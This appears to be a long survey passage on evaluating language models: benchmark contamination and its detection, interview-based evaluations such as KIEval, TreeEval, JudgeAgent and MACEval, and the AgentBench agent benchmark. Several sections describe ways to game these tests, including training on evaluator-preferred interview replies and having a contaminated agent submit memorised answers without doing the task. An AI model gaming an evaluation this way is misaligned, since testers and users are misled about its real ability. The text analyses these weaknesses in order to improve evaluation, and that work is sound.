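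Later training does not always remove the traces of a leak. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, that researchers trained on data differing only in whether it included certain documents. After the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% of the difference in the models' behaviour on these documents remained. The researchers could measure this because they had a version trained without the documents, which outsiders never have for a commercial system. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes comparing the model with itself instead. Testers put other examples from the benchmark before a question and measure how the model's confidence changes.

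*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that test sets have entered the pretraining data of recent models. It also reports early signs that models memorized hidden tests during later stages of training. Investigators need methods for both kinds of leak.

### The suspicion about Yi-6B

Loss-based detection missed the leak in fine-tuning, so Yu and colleagues suggest using the interviews to look for signs of contamination. A model that does much better on a benchmark than in interviews about the same questions may have trained on the benchmark. Testers need only the model's replies, so this method also works with commercial models.

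Of the seven models, Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had the highest average accuracy on the five benchmarks, 75.4%, ahead of GPT-3.5 and the much larger LLaMA 2 70B. But its average interview score was only 74.3, close to those of other small models. The difference was largest on C-Eval, the Chinese exam benchmark, where Yi-6B got 71.5% of the questions right and GPT-3.5 got 50.8%. Among the other six models, accuracy and interview scores on C-Eval had a correlation of 0.92. Including Yi-6B lowered it to 0.43.

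These results justify a closer look at Yi-6B, but they do not prove contamination. Its Chinese developer probably used more Chinese text, which would help on a Chinese exam. Yi-6B also came third in the C-Eval interviews, ahead of LLaMA 2 13B. Its chat training may have been weak, and a model that knows a lot but converses badly would produce the same pattern. Yi-6B scored lowest of the seven models on MT-Bench and second lowest on AlpacaEval, two chatbot tests that don't take their questions from these exams.

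The warning sign might also be absent when a contaminated model converses well, because good chat training raises the interview score and so narrows the gap.

### Similar experiments on newer models

Two later systems provide related evidence, though neither repeats KIEval's experiment. The *JudgeAgent* paper (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B on test questions from MedQA, a medical exam, and MultiHop-RAG, whose questions require facts from several documents. The models' scores on those questions rose, but on new questions that JudgeAgent developed from them, the contaminated models did about as well as the clean ones.

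That result is better evidence of resistance than a fall would be, because we would expect it from models that had memorised some answers but not otherwise changed. Unlike the basic LLaMA 2 model, all three had already been trained for chat before the leak, and this training may have made them harder to damage. The result also suggests that the large drop in the KIEval experiment came from how the team trained its models.

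*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) had less clear results. It trained two open models, OLMoE and Zephyr, on the MATH test and then gave them modified versions of the test problems. After training on the test alone, OLMoE solved 84% of the original problems but only 8% of the modified ones. Clean versions of the model, which had not been trained on the test, solved 5–6% of the modified problems. But when the training data also included MATH's ordinary practice problems, OLMoE solved 15% of the modified ones, against 5% for a clean model with the same practice. For Zephyr, the figures were 17% and 1%. Training on the test seems to have helped somewhat even on modified problems. This experiment did not test follow-up questions, so it provides little evidence about them.

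### Controls that would settle the question

A few additions to the KIEval experiment would help separate a lack of understanding from damaged conversation:

- Train a control model on the same number of science questions from outside the test, in the same format and for as many passes. If its interview score falls just as much, the exam-style training is to blame and the leak is not.
- Leak only half of the benchmark, as Wang and colleagues did, and hold interviews about both halves. General damage would lower both scores equally. If the model does better on the leaked half, the leak has helped, even if both scores are below those of a clean model.
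- Mix the leaked questions with enough ordinary conversation that the model still chats as well as before. This is also more realistic, since a company would hardly release a chatbot that keeps losing the thread.
- Repeat every training run several times, to find out how much the scores vary by chance.

None of these would show what happens when a developer trains a model for the interviews themselves, which Yu and colleagues did not try. Their code and the interactor's instructions are public, so a developer could run thousands of interviews on public benchmarks, keep the replies that the evaluator rates highly and train a new model on them.

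The opening questions are the easiest to prepare for. At a temperature of zero, the interactor's first question depends only on the seed question and the candidate's answer. If that answer is one of four options, each seed question has at most four possible openings, so a test with 200 seed questions has at most 800. The reply to the opening makes up 29% of the score in a full interview. Later questions vary more because they depend on the candidate's earlier replies, but a model could still learn the style the evaluator rewards, such as short replies that stay on topic and keep the same position when challenged.

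In the BeyondBench experiment, training on a generator's output greatly raised scores on new puzzles from the same generator. Researchers could test for a similar effect with KIEval by training a candidate on interviews about history and law and then interviewing it about science. If its interview score on science rose while its accuracy on fresh science questions stayed the same, the gain would have come from learning how to be interviewed.

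## Later interview designs: feedback, topic trees and adjusted difficulty

Researchers have since adapted the KIEval design in systems where the interactor can give the candidate feedback, start from a topic instead of a seed question, look up background texts, or make the questions easier or harder. These changes help testers learn more about each candidate but make candidates harder to compare.

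### Feedback after a wrong answer

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, GPT-4o interviews the candidate model and evaluates its answers. It usually starts by modifying the seed question. If the candidate answers wrongly, GPT-4o gives a hint without revealing the solution, and the candidate tries again. GPT-4o then asks a follow-up question. The system reports a score for each attempt, so testers can see how well a candidate corrects itself.

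The clearest results come from 316 reasoning questions from MINT, an older multi-turn benchmark, which the team left unmodified. The table gives the percentage of questions each candidate had solved after one, two and three attempts:

| Candidate | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 83.2 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.8 | 75.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7 | 67.3 | 73.3 |
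| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 64.4 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.5 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 15.5 | 38.9 | 50.9 |

DeepSeek-Math started behind Qwen2.5-Math and finished almost 17 points ahead. A single-answer test would not have shown this change. But a second attempt can help even without a useful hint. On the multiple-choice questions, for example, learning that an answer is wrong rules out one option. A control group told only "wrong, try again" would show how much the hints contribute.

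The results on MATH are harder to interpret. To prevent candidates from reciting solutions, GPT-4o replaced numbers in the problems with letters, and its instructions were to remove information that the solution requires. In one problem, it replaced all four numbers under a square root, which left no single correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B first guessed that the three unknown whole numbers were all 1. By the time it solved the problem, it was using the original numbers, presumably because GPT-4o had supplied them. GPT-4o's own score as a candidate rose from 44.4% to 63.6% over three attempts, which may therefore be partly because it was given missing information.

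Hints can also be wrong. When the researchers checked samples of GPT-4o's work, they approved 89.5% of its modified questions, 85.8% of its feedback and 93.8% of its follow-up questions. With Llama 3.1 8B as interactor, they approved only 58.1% of the feedback. In the square-root interview, the candidate made two errors that cancelled out when it explained its solution. It simplified 234/52 to 9/4 instead of 9/2, and later took the square root of 32 to be 4. GPT-4o missed both errors and criticised a multiplication by two that does not appear in the reply.

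When a candidate solves a maths problem correctly, GPT-4o follows up by asking it to explain its reasoning. After repeated failure, GPT-4o asks about the concept or misreading behind the mistake. When GPT-4o was itself the candidate, it correctly answered 99% of the follow-ups to correct solutions and 17% of those after repeated failure. The paper uses these questions to find out why a model fails rather than to rank models.

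### Questions that branch from a topic

Li, Lan and Yang (2024), in *TreeEval*, do without seed questions. Their system compares two models, one of which serves as a fixed reference:

1. The interactor, GPT-4, writes a question on a topic such as technology and communication, and both models answer it.
2. An evaluator compares the answers twice, in both orders. If it prefers the same answer both times, that model gets 2 points and the other gets none. Otherwise, each gets 1 point.
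3. A clear win ends the branch. After a tie, the system extracts subtopics from the two answers and picks up to three that fit the topic but differ from one another.
4. GPT-4 writes several possible questions on each subtopic. The system keeps the one that best fits the subtopic and least resembles earlier questions.

Branches stop at a depth of three. In one example, the topic of technology and communication led to a question about 5G and smart cities, then to one about 5G and smart homes.

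The tree grows only where the two models are hard to tell apart. With Mistral 7B as the reference, a comparison with the much stronger Yi-34B took about 32 questions, and one with the similar Xwin-LM-13B took about 62. The average comparison took 45 questions, while AlpacaEval 2.0 uses about 800. The two tests' rankings of six models correlated at 0.83, which is not quite statistically significant with so few models. In a second group of nine models, the correlation was 0.70.

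The final score is a weighted average of the points, in which each question has the weight

w = (1/d) · o · (1 / (1 + σ²))^0.4

Here d is the question's distance from the start of the tree, and o is 1 if the subtopic came from the losing model's answer and 0.5 otherwise. The variance σ² measures how much results differ among questions at the same branch point. The paper argues that deeper questions matter more because the contest there is closer, but the factor 1/d gives them less weight.

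Li and colleagues say that their method inherently avoids leaks because every session has new questions. They did not test this by contaminating a model. The topics come from a fixed list, so a developer could have GPT-4 write thousands of questions on them and train a model on good answers. The method also has no answer key because it doesn't use seed questions, so marking depends on what the evaluator knows.

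### Follow-ups based on background texts

An interactor that relies on its own knowledge may generate narrow or mistaken questions. JudgeAgent instead bases its follow-up questions on a benchmark's reference texts, such as medical textbooks. It splits the texts into passages and uses GPT-4.1 to list the entities in each one, such as diseases or organs. It then builds a graph that links any two entities that occur in the same passage or document.

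To write a follow-up question, JudgeAgent takes an entity from the seed questions and finds it in the graph. It then moves from one related entity to the next, collecting a passage at each step, and GPT-4.1 writes a question and answer from the collected text. In one interview, seed questions about abdominal injuries led to passages on ruptured spleens and injuries to the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The candidate, GLM4-Flash, wrongly answered every question involving a duodenal injury, which revealed a gap that a single wrong answer would not have located.

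### Adjusting the difficulty

JudgeAgent also chooses the difficulty of each follow-up. The candidate first answers a batch of three seed questions and then up to three follow-ups. A correct answer earns 1 point for an easy question, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If e, m and h are the numbers of correct easy, medium and hard answers, and n is the number of questions so far, the average is

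A = (1 · e + 1.5 · m + 2 · h) / n

An average of up to 0.5 leads to an easy question, an average above 0.5 and up to 1 to a medium one, and anything higher to a hard one. Seed questions without a difficulty label count as medium, so a batch of three has these possible outcomes:

| Correct seed answers | Average | First follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Easy |
| 1 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 | Easy |
| 2 | 3 / 3 = 1 | Medium |
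| 3 | 4.5 / 3 = 1.5 | Hard |

The average keeps changing during the interview. A candidate that got all three seed questions right and then fails a hard question has an average of 4.5 / 4 = 1.125, so it gets another hard question. If it fails that too, its average falls to 0.9 and the next question is medium.

The seed answers affect question difficulty for the rest of the interview. A candidate with one correct seed answer gets an easy follow-up, and a correct reply raises its average to 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. It then gets a medium question, and another correct reply raises the average to 4 / 5 = 0.8. The next question is also medium, and the interview ends there, so this candidate never gets a hard question even if it answers every follow-up correctly.

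The team chose the cut-offs to divide the range from 0 to 1.5 into equal thirds. The difficulty labels come from the instructions given to GPT-4.1, not from how often models answer the questions correctly. Under those instructions, easy questions test recall, medium ones test understanding and hard ones test complex reasoning.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MACEval*, use a more measurable kind of difficulty. Their interactor asks ten questions at each level and moves up until the candidate gets all ten wrong. Each task has a number that sets the level, such as the number of digits in a multiplication or the number of items in a binary tree, a structure in which each item branches into at most two others. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, which amounts to adding up the accuracy at each level:

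score = ACC(1) + ACC(2) + ACC(3) + …

If a candidate solves ten, eight, three and then none of the ten questions at successive levels, its score is 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.1 and its highest level is 3. On binary trees, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 3.1, but GPT-4o reached level 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reached level 5.

This score has no fixed maximum, so models can't reach a top score as they improve. But the paper acknowledges that the method needs tasks whose difficulty can be expressed as a number. These tasks also resemble those that question generators produce, and a developer could train a model on them in the same way.

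### Several interactors in a network

MACEval can also arrange several models in a network. In a line, the candidate moves from one interactor to the next. In a star, several interactors question the same candidate, and the system can average their scores. A tree leads from basic skills to more complex ones, and a hybrid network can include discussions between candidates. In each case, a separate supervisor model checks for repeated or unsuitable questions.

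Passing the conversation from one interactor to the next reduced the number of faulty questions. When GPT-4o wrote arithmetic problems with several operations, 50% were repeats or had the wrong format, compared with 4% after it received the record of an earlier arithmetic task.

Even with a network, an interactor that cannot solve its own questions writes unreliable answer keys. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the binary-tree questions, 56% of its answer keys were wrong. The team therefore uses an ordinary program to calculate the answers to tree, arithmetic and shortest-path questions.

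Chen, Sun and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.95 between their results and those of LiveBench and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They did not test any deliberately contaminated models, and agreement with other rankings cannot show how a leak would affect the score.

### Interviews with contaminated models

The contamination experiment in *JudgeAgent* compared three models before and after fine-tuning on the seed questions. Each model answered every question five times, and the answer counted as correct if at least three attempts were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the leak, for the seed questions and the first follow-up:

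| Model | MedQA, seed | MedQA, follow-up | MultiHop-RAG, seed | MultiHop-RAG, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2 → 82.5 | 69.9 → 65.6 | 48.8 → 88.5 | 28.3 → 29.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.9 → 62.7 | 59.4 → 53.2 | 59.5 → 92.2 | 37.8 → 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9 → 94.2 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 46.3 → 88.9 | 20.6 → 26.6 |

The leak raised scores on the seed questions by 5 to 43 points. In the three rounds of follow-ups, scores changed by between −6.8 and +6.0 points. Mistral's scores fell in every round on both benchmarks, while Qwen2.5's rose by 6.0, 3.9 and 3.3 points on MultiHop-RAG.

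Contamination could give a larger advantage than the scores show, because a model that has memorised the seed answers does well at the start and the difficulty rule then gives it harder follow-ups. If Llama 3 8B's chance of success is the same on every MultiHop-RAG question, the clean version gets all three seed questions right in 0.488³ = 12% of batches and the contaminated version in 0.885³ = 69%. The contaminated version would then start with a hard follow-up almost six times as often. Equal scores would mean the contaminated version did as well on harder questions.

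The two versions' scores are directly comparable if both answered the same follow-up questions, but the paper does not say whether they did. If each version had its own interview, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the leak from the change in difficulty. Giving both versions the same questions, or reporting the results for each difficulty level, would separate the two effects.

The contamination test in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* covered only the modified seed questions. The contaminated versions of OLMoE and Zephyr kept a small advantage on the modified MATH problems. Part of this advantage may arise because the modified problems leave out numbers that a model could fill in if it had memorized the originals.

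The team also used DepthQA, a set of science and mathematics questions with long answers. GPT-4o wrote new questions that the old reference solutions could still answer. For example, it replaced a question about the properties of straight lines with one about parallel and perpendicular lines. The score is the share of a candidate's factual statements that are correct. On the new questions, a clean OLMoE scored 71%, and a version trained only on the test scored 80%. Two versions that also trained on other material scored 73% and 70%. The clean Zephyr scored 80%, and the contaminated versions scored 83–88%. Contaminated models should have some advantage, because a model that has memorised the reference solution has already seen the facts it needs.

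### Comparing candidates that took different tests

A fixed test is most informative about models whose ability matches its difficulty. Weak models fail nearly every question on a test that is too hard, so testers learn little about what they can do, and strong models all score close to 100% on one that is too easy. Adapting the questions to each model avoids both problems, but two models may then get the same score for different reasons. Under JudgeAgent's rule, a model that answers all its easy questions correctly averages 1 point, and so does one that answers half its hard questions correctly. Whether they are equally good depends on whether a hard question should be worth twice as many points as an easy one.

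Adaptive exams for people have the same problem. Their designers usually try out each question on many people beforehand so that the score can account for its difficulty. This is impossible when an interactor writes its questions during the interview, although designers could still measure the average difficulty of each type of question.

In TreeEval, both models in a comparison answer the same questions, so each comparison is fair, but how two models rank can depend on which reference model they are compared with. The two scores in each comparison add up to 5. Vicuna-33B lost to Mistral 7B with a score of 1.61. But against Yi-34B, Vicuna scored 2.10 and Mistral scored 1.52, which ranks Vicuna higher.

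In MACEval, all candidates move up through the same levels but get different questions, and the choice of interactor affects their results. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.8 in arithmetic with Gemini 2.5 Pro as interactor and 1.4 with DeepSeek-V3. In a debugging task, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached level 17 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only level 13 with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. A fair comparison needs at least the same interactor for every candidate.

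LLM-as-an-Interviewer has the most practical solution. All models first answer the same seed questions, and only the feedback and follow-ups vary. Testers can rank the models by their first answers and use the rest of the interview to study their weaknesses. However, the ranking then depends on the seed questions, which need their own protection against contamination.

### Whether useful advice proves an accurate evaluation

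After each interview, JudgeAgent writes a report on the candidate's weaknesses, with advice on how to improve. To check the report, the researchers give the candidate this advice and ask the same seed questions again. On MedQA, GLM4-Flash improved from 80.1% to 92.8% and GPT-4.1 from 85.0% to 92.4%. *JudgeAgent* treats such gains as evidence that the evaluation found real gaps in the candidates' knowledge.

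This is weak evidence, because the evaluator sees the correct answers when it writes the advice. It is told to make suggestions "ensuring the LLM can answer correctly for the same questions". The advice is not supposed to state the answers, but it can point towards them. When the team skipped the follow-ups and based the advice on the seed questions alone, GLM4-Flash gained 6.4 points rather than 12.7, and GPT-4.1 gained 4.8 rather than 7.5. At least half the improvement for these two models therefore did not depend on the interview.

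A second experiment addresses part of this objection by giving candidates advice from other questions that shared a medical term with the one being asked. GLM4-Flash gained 7.1 points, compared with 9.1 from advice on the question itself, and GPT-4.1 gained 5.6, compared with 6.9. The advice evidently contained useful medical information and not just hints about particular answers.

Even so, advice might raise a candidate's score without accurately diagnosing its weaknesses, as a good page of general revision notes might. To test the diagnosis, researchers could give each candidate the advice written for a different one. If that helped just as much, the improvement would not depend on identifying the candidate's own weaknesses. They should also repeat the questions without any advice, to see how much a second attempt helps.

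An accurate evaluation can also fail this check, because telling a model that it reasons badly won't necessarily improve its reasoning. On MultiHop-RAG, the advice corrected Qwen3's answers to 17.5% of the questions but turned its answers to another 11.1% from right to wrong. When the team put nine seed questions in each batch instead of three, the advice lowered accuracy on MedQA.

A more direct check would use the report to predict which new questions the candidate will get right, then ask those questions without giving advice. Predictions based on the report would have to be more accurate than predictions based on the candidate's score on the seed questions.

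## Tasks in a working environment: AgentBench

In an interview, a language model writes the follow-up questions and often grades the replies, so the interviewer's mistakes affect the score. To test whether a model can carry out a task, testers can instead let it act in a working environment, such as a command line or a shopping website. After each action, the model sees the environment's response. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines eight such environments in one benchmark and tests 27 language models as agents.

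### Instruction, action, observation

Each task begins with an instruction. The agent replies with a short written thought and one action. The environment carries out the action and returns the result, called an observation. The agent then chooses its next action, and this continues until the agent submits an answer, reports that it has finished, makes a disqualifying error or runs out of turns.

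Liu and colleagues describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has six parts, written (S, A, T, R, U, O):

- S is the set of possible states of the environment. On a computer, a state includes every file, user account and setting.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- T is a function from S × A to S. It gives the new state that results when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state.
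- R is the function that assigns the reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- U is the set of task instructions.
- O is the set of observations the agent can receive.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The process is "partially observable" because the agent sees the output of its commands but never the whole state. For example, it has to run a command to find out what a folder contains.

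The agent therefore relies on the record of its earlier actions and observations. Liu and colleagues limited this record to about 3,500 tokens. When the record exceeded that limit, the system kept the instruction, dropped the oldest exchanges and told the agent how many messages were missing. In a long task, an agent could lose the record of places it had already searched.

### The eight environments

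| Environment | Example task | Agent's actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Make the files in a directory read-only, except the user's own | Linux commands | Share of tasks solved |
| Database | Find how many medals the United States won | Commands in SQL, a database language | Share of tasks solved |
| Knowledge graph | Find which instruments Nobel Prize winners from Minnesota play | Seven tools for searching Freebase, a huge collection of linked facts | Overlap with the correct answers (F1) |
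| Card game | Beat a program in a battle between teams of fish | Choosing a fish and a move | Win rate |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Work out the story behind a man's death after a bowl of turtle soup | Yes-or-no questions | Share of the plot worked out |
| Household | Put a pan on the dining table | Actions from a list, such as opening a cabinet | Share of tasks solved |
| Web shopping | Find a redwood-coloured bedspread set for less than $70 | Searching and clicking | How well the chosen product fits the request |
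| Web browsing | Book the cheapest flight from Beijing to Los Angeles | Clicking, typing and selecting | Share of correct steps |

The expected number of turns ranges from about five for a database or shopping task to about 35 for a household task.

Most scores come from automatic checks of the result. If a database task is to find information, a program compares the agent's answer with the correct one, ignoring the order of items. If the task is to add or change data, the program computes a hash, a short code derived from the table's contents, and compares it with the hash of a correctly edited table. The agent can use any SQL commands that produce the right table.

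Knowledge-graph questions often have several correct answers, so the score gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the agent found. Suppose there are four correct answers and the agent gives three answers, two of which are correct. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is about 0.57.

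The card-game score is less clear. Liu and colleagues call it a win rate, but a win rate over 20 games would be a multiple of 5%, and GPT-4 scored 74.5. The score probably includes partial credit for games the agent lost.

### An operating-system task, turn by turn

The instructions for every operating-system task include a worked example in which the agent has to count the files in /etc, a directory of system settings. In each turn, the agent can run commands, submit an answer or report that it has finished.

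1. The agent runs `ls /etc`, which lists the contents of the directory. The list is too long, so the system cuts it off.
2. The agent notes that the list is incomplete. It runs `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, which puts each name on its own line and counts the lines. The system returns the number 220.
3. The agent submits 220 as its answer.

The second command depends on the result of the first. An agent that counted only the names it could see would have submitted the wrong number. The wording of the task also matters. The command counts subdirectories such as cron.hourly and skips hidden files, so 220 is correct only in a loose sense of "files".

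In the test itself, a script first sets up the computer with the files and users the task needs. The agent then has eight turns. If it finishes in time, a series of checking scripts f₁, f₂, … decides whether it succeeded:

oₖ = fₖ(o₀, o₁, …, oₖ₋₁)

Here o₀ is the agent's answer, and each later o is the output of one script, which the following scripts can use. The agent passes only if every script ends without an error. Scripts can also check changes the agent makes to the computer. In one public task that Steel.dev's *AgentBench* page reproduces, the agent must create a command called calc that evaluates arithmetic expressions. The result must be within 0.00001 of the correct value, but the agent can write the command in any way.

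To create these tasks, the team collected 6,000 questions and solutions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Eight annotators with programming experience chose difficult ones and turned them into tasks, spending about two hours on each. About half the tasks came from people, and GPT-4 wrote most of the others. The team kept GPT-4's tasks only if their sample solutions passed the checking scripts. Passing shows that the solution and the scripts agree, but both could still fail to match the instruction.

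### Combining eight results into one score

An ordinary average of the eight results would give the most weight to environments where models score high, such as web shopping. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each result by the average of the tested models in that environment, and then average the eight values:

overall score = (1/8) · Σ sᵢ / mᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's result in environment i and mᵢ is the average result of the 27 models. GPT-4's score works out as follows:

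| Environment | GPT-4 | Average model | GPT-4 divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |

The last column adds up to 32.06, and dividing by eight gives GPT-4 a score of 4.01. A model with average results in every environment would score 1, so GPT-4 did about four times as well as the average model.

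The averages stay fixed so that researchers can compare later models on the same scale, but this means the weights still depend on what models found difficult in 2023. The puzzles count most because hardly any model could solve them. Ten extra points raise the overall score by 0.36 if they come from the puzzles, but by only 0.04 if they come from web shopping. If the maximum is 100 in every environment, a perfect model would score about 10.1 overall, and over a third of that would come from the puzzles. Once models do well in the other environments, the puzzles could largely decide the ranking.

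### The first results

GPT-4 had the best result in six of the eight environments, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly ahead in the other two, the database and web shopping. Anthropic's Claude 2 came second overall with a score of 2.49. The eight commercial models averaged 2.15, and the 19 open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.51. The best open model, Meta's CodeLlama 34B, scored 0.96. The conference version of the paper, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3 Opus with 3.11 and the Chinese model GLM-4 with 2.89, which raised the commercial average to 2.32.

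Liu and colleagues also compared Meta's CodeLlama models, which had extra training on program code, with its general Llama 2 models. CodeLlama 13B scored higher than Llama 2 13B in web shopping (43.8 to 25.3) but lower in the card game (0.0 to 26.4). They suggest that training on code helps with fixed procedures but may harm general thinking. The card game is weak evidence of this harm, because a model could also score zero by giving its moves in the wrong format.

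### How tasks ended

The researchers recorded how each task ended. The table gives percentages across all models and omits cases where the record became too long for the model, which made up at most 3.5% in any environment.

| Environment | Normal end | Wrong format | Invalid action | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
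| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

With all environments weighted equally, about 33% of tasks ended because of the turn limit, 14% because of format errors and 10% because of invalid actions. The turn-limit figure includes tasks in which the agent kept repeating itself.

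A task can end normally without succeeding. In the operating system environment, 75% of tasks ended normally but the average success rate was 10.8%, so most of the submitted answers or changes were wrong. In the household environment, the two figures were almost equal, at 13.1% and 13.0%, presumably because the game ends normally only when the agent reaches the goal.

Reaching the turn limit isn't always a complete failure. In the puzzles, the agent keeps its credit for the parts of the plot it has worked out, so the 82.5% of attempts that reached the limit include some partial successes.

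Format errors were most common in the database task because its rules were strict. An agent failed as soon as the system could not read one of its replies. Liu and colleagues suspect that some models fell back on a similar format from their training data. In the household task, agents often chose an action that was not on the list. The 2023 scores therefore reflect both how well models followed the benchmark's rules and how well they could solve the tasks, and training on those rules could raise a score considerably.

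### The function-calling edition

The current edition, AgentBench FC (short for "function calling"), changes how agents give commands. The model names a tool and fills in its inputs in a standard structure, so the environment doesn't have to find a command in ordinary text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the original benchmark, describe this edition in *AgentRL*, along with a system for training agents.

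This edition uses five of the eight environments and leaves out the card game, the puzzles and web browsing. Zhang and colleagues ran each task set four times at a temperature of 0.8, whereas the original used a temperature of zero. The overall score is now the ordinary average of the five success rates. The table shows some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Web shopping | Average |
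|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 69.0 | 68.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 38.3 | 58.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 34.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.4 | 60.4 | 50.2 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 38.5 | 27.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.1 | 55.8 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 27.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained in these environments | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 70.4 |

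The large gap between commercial and open models had mostly closed by then. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, came within three points of GPT-5.

These results cannot be compared with those from 2023, because the interface and the temperature had changed and web shopping no longer gave partial credit. GPT-5 scored lower than the original GPT-4 had in three of the five environments, including the household (65.4 against 78.0) and web shopping (33.7 against 61.1), but that doesn't mean it is the weaker agent. Technical problems can also affect scores. In the notes for version 0.2, found in a GitHub copy of the project titled *AgentBench*, the developers warn that the knowledge-graph tasks depend on an unstable online service and recommend that testers install their own copy of that service.

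In April 2026, the trained Qwen2.5-32B led Steel.dev's ranking for the function-calling edition with 70.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest among models without this special training, at 58.9%. The ranking predates the strongest current models, so it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains on the benchmark. Researchers still use parts of the benchmark. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), an agent safety study from October, includes 109 household tasks in the function-calling format.

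Zhang and colleagues had trained all of the top five models with reinforcement learning in the benchmark's own environments. For the household and web shopping environments, they used the official training tasks. For the other three, they used OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 to write new tasks and added database questions from another benchmark. They report no check for overlap between the generated tasks and the test tasks.

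As with BeyondBench, such training can help even without overlap. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's average by 33 points on AgentBench FC but by only 1.5 points on BFCL-v3, another test of function calling. Training in a single environment could reduce performance elsewhere. After training on database tasks alone, the smaller Qwen2.5-14B solved 73.9% of the database tasks, up from 48.4%, but only 0.2% of the household tasks, down from 8.7%.

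Much of the improvement came from learning to finish tasks within the turn limit. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B completed 7% of household tasks and reached the limit in 68%. After training in all five environments, it completed 93% and reached the limit in 7%. When asked to put a saltshaker in a drawer, the untrained model failed four times because it kept searching the cabinets and submitting actions without the required tool. The trained model succeeded all four times by going to the countertops first. Unlike looking for salt on a countertop, which makes sense in any kitchen, knowing how to submit an action is useful mainly in this benchmark.

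### What a leak could give away

Two agents can solve the same AgentBench task with different commands and see different output. A memorised trajectory may therefore not help a model once it has taken a different step. This variety offers some protection against contamination, but the tasks, tools, starting conditions and success checks are fixed.

If the transition function T is deterministic, the same starting state and actions always lead to the same final state. A model that has memorised a successful series of commands for a task could therefore succeed by repeating it.

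A contaminated model could pass many tasks by submitting a memorised answer. For example, one public operating-system task asks how many hidden files are in the directory /home. The setup and the correct number are the same every time, so the model could submit the number in the first turn without running a command. The same is true of database questions. When the task is to change files or data, the model has to make the change, but it could still use memorised commands.

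The knowledge graph task is better protected against memorised answers. In one example, the agent must find the designer of a rocket engine with two given features. It searches for engines with each feature, and the system stores the results as variables #0 and #1. The agent then combines these into #2 and looks up the designer of the remaining engines, which gives #3. Its final answer must be "#3" rather than the designer's name. A contaminated model that knows only the name would still have to find the right series of searches. But the series can also leak, and Liu and colleagues derived the correct ones from annotations in earlier research.

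Much of the material was public before AgentBench existed. The household, web shopping and web browsing environments come from the published datasets ALFWorld, WebShop and Mind2Web. Liu and colleagues count the other five environments as new, but the database questions come from five older datasets and the knowledge-graph questions from three. The puzzles come from the web, and the card game from a 2021 student competition. Many of the operating-system tasks are based on Stack Overflow questions whose solutions are online.

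To guard against leaks in the database tasks, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo add rows to the tables, write new commands for adding and changing data, and reword instructions. But for tasks that only retrieve information, they mainly selected existing questions. Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that rewording such questions would have given little protection.

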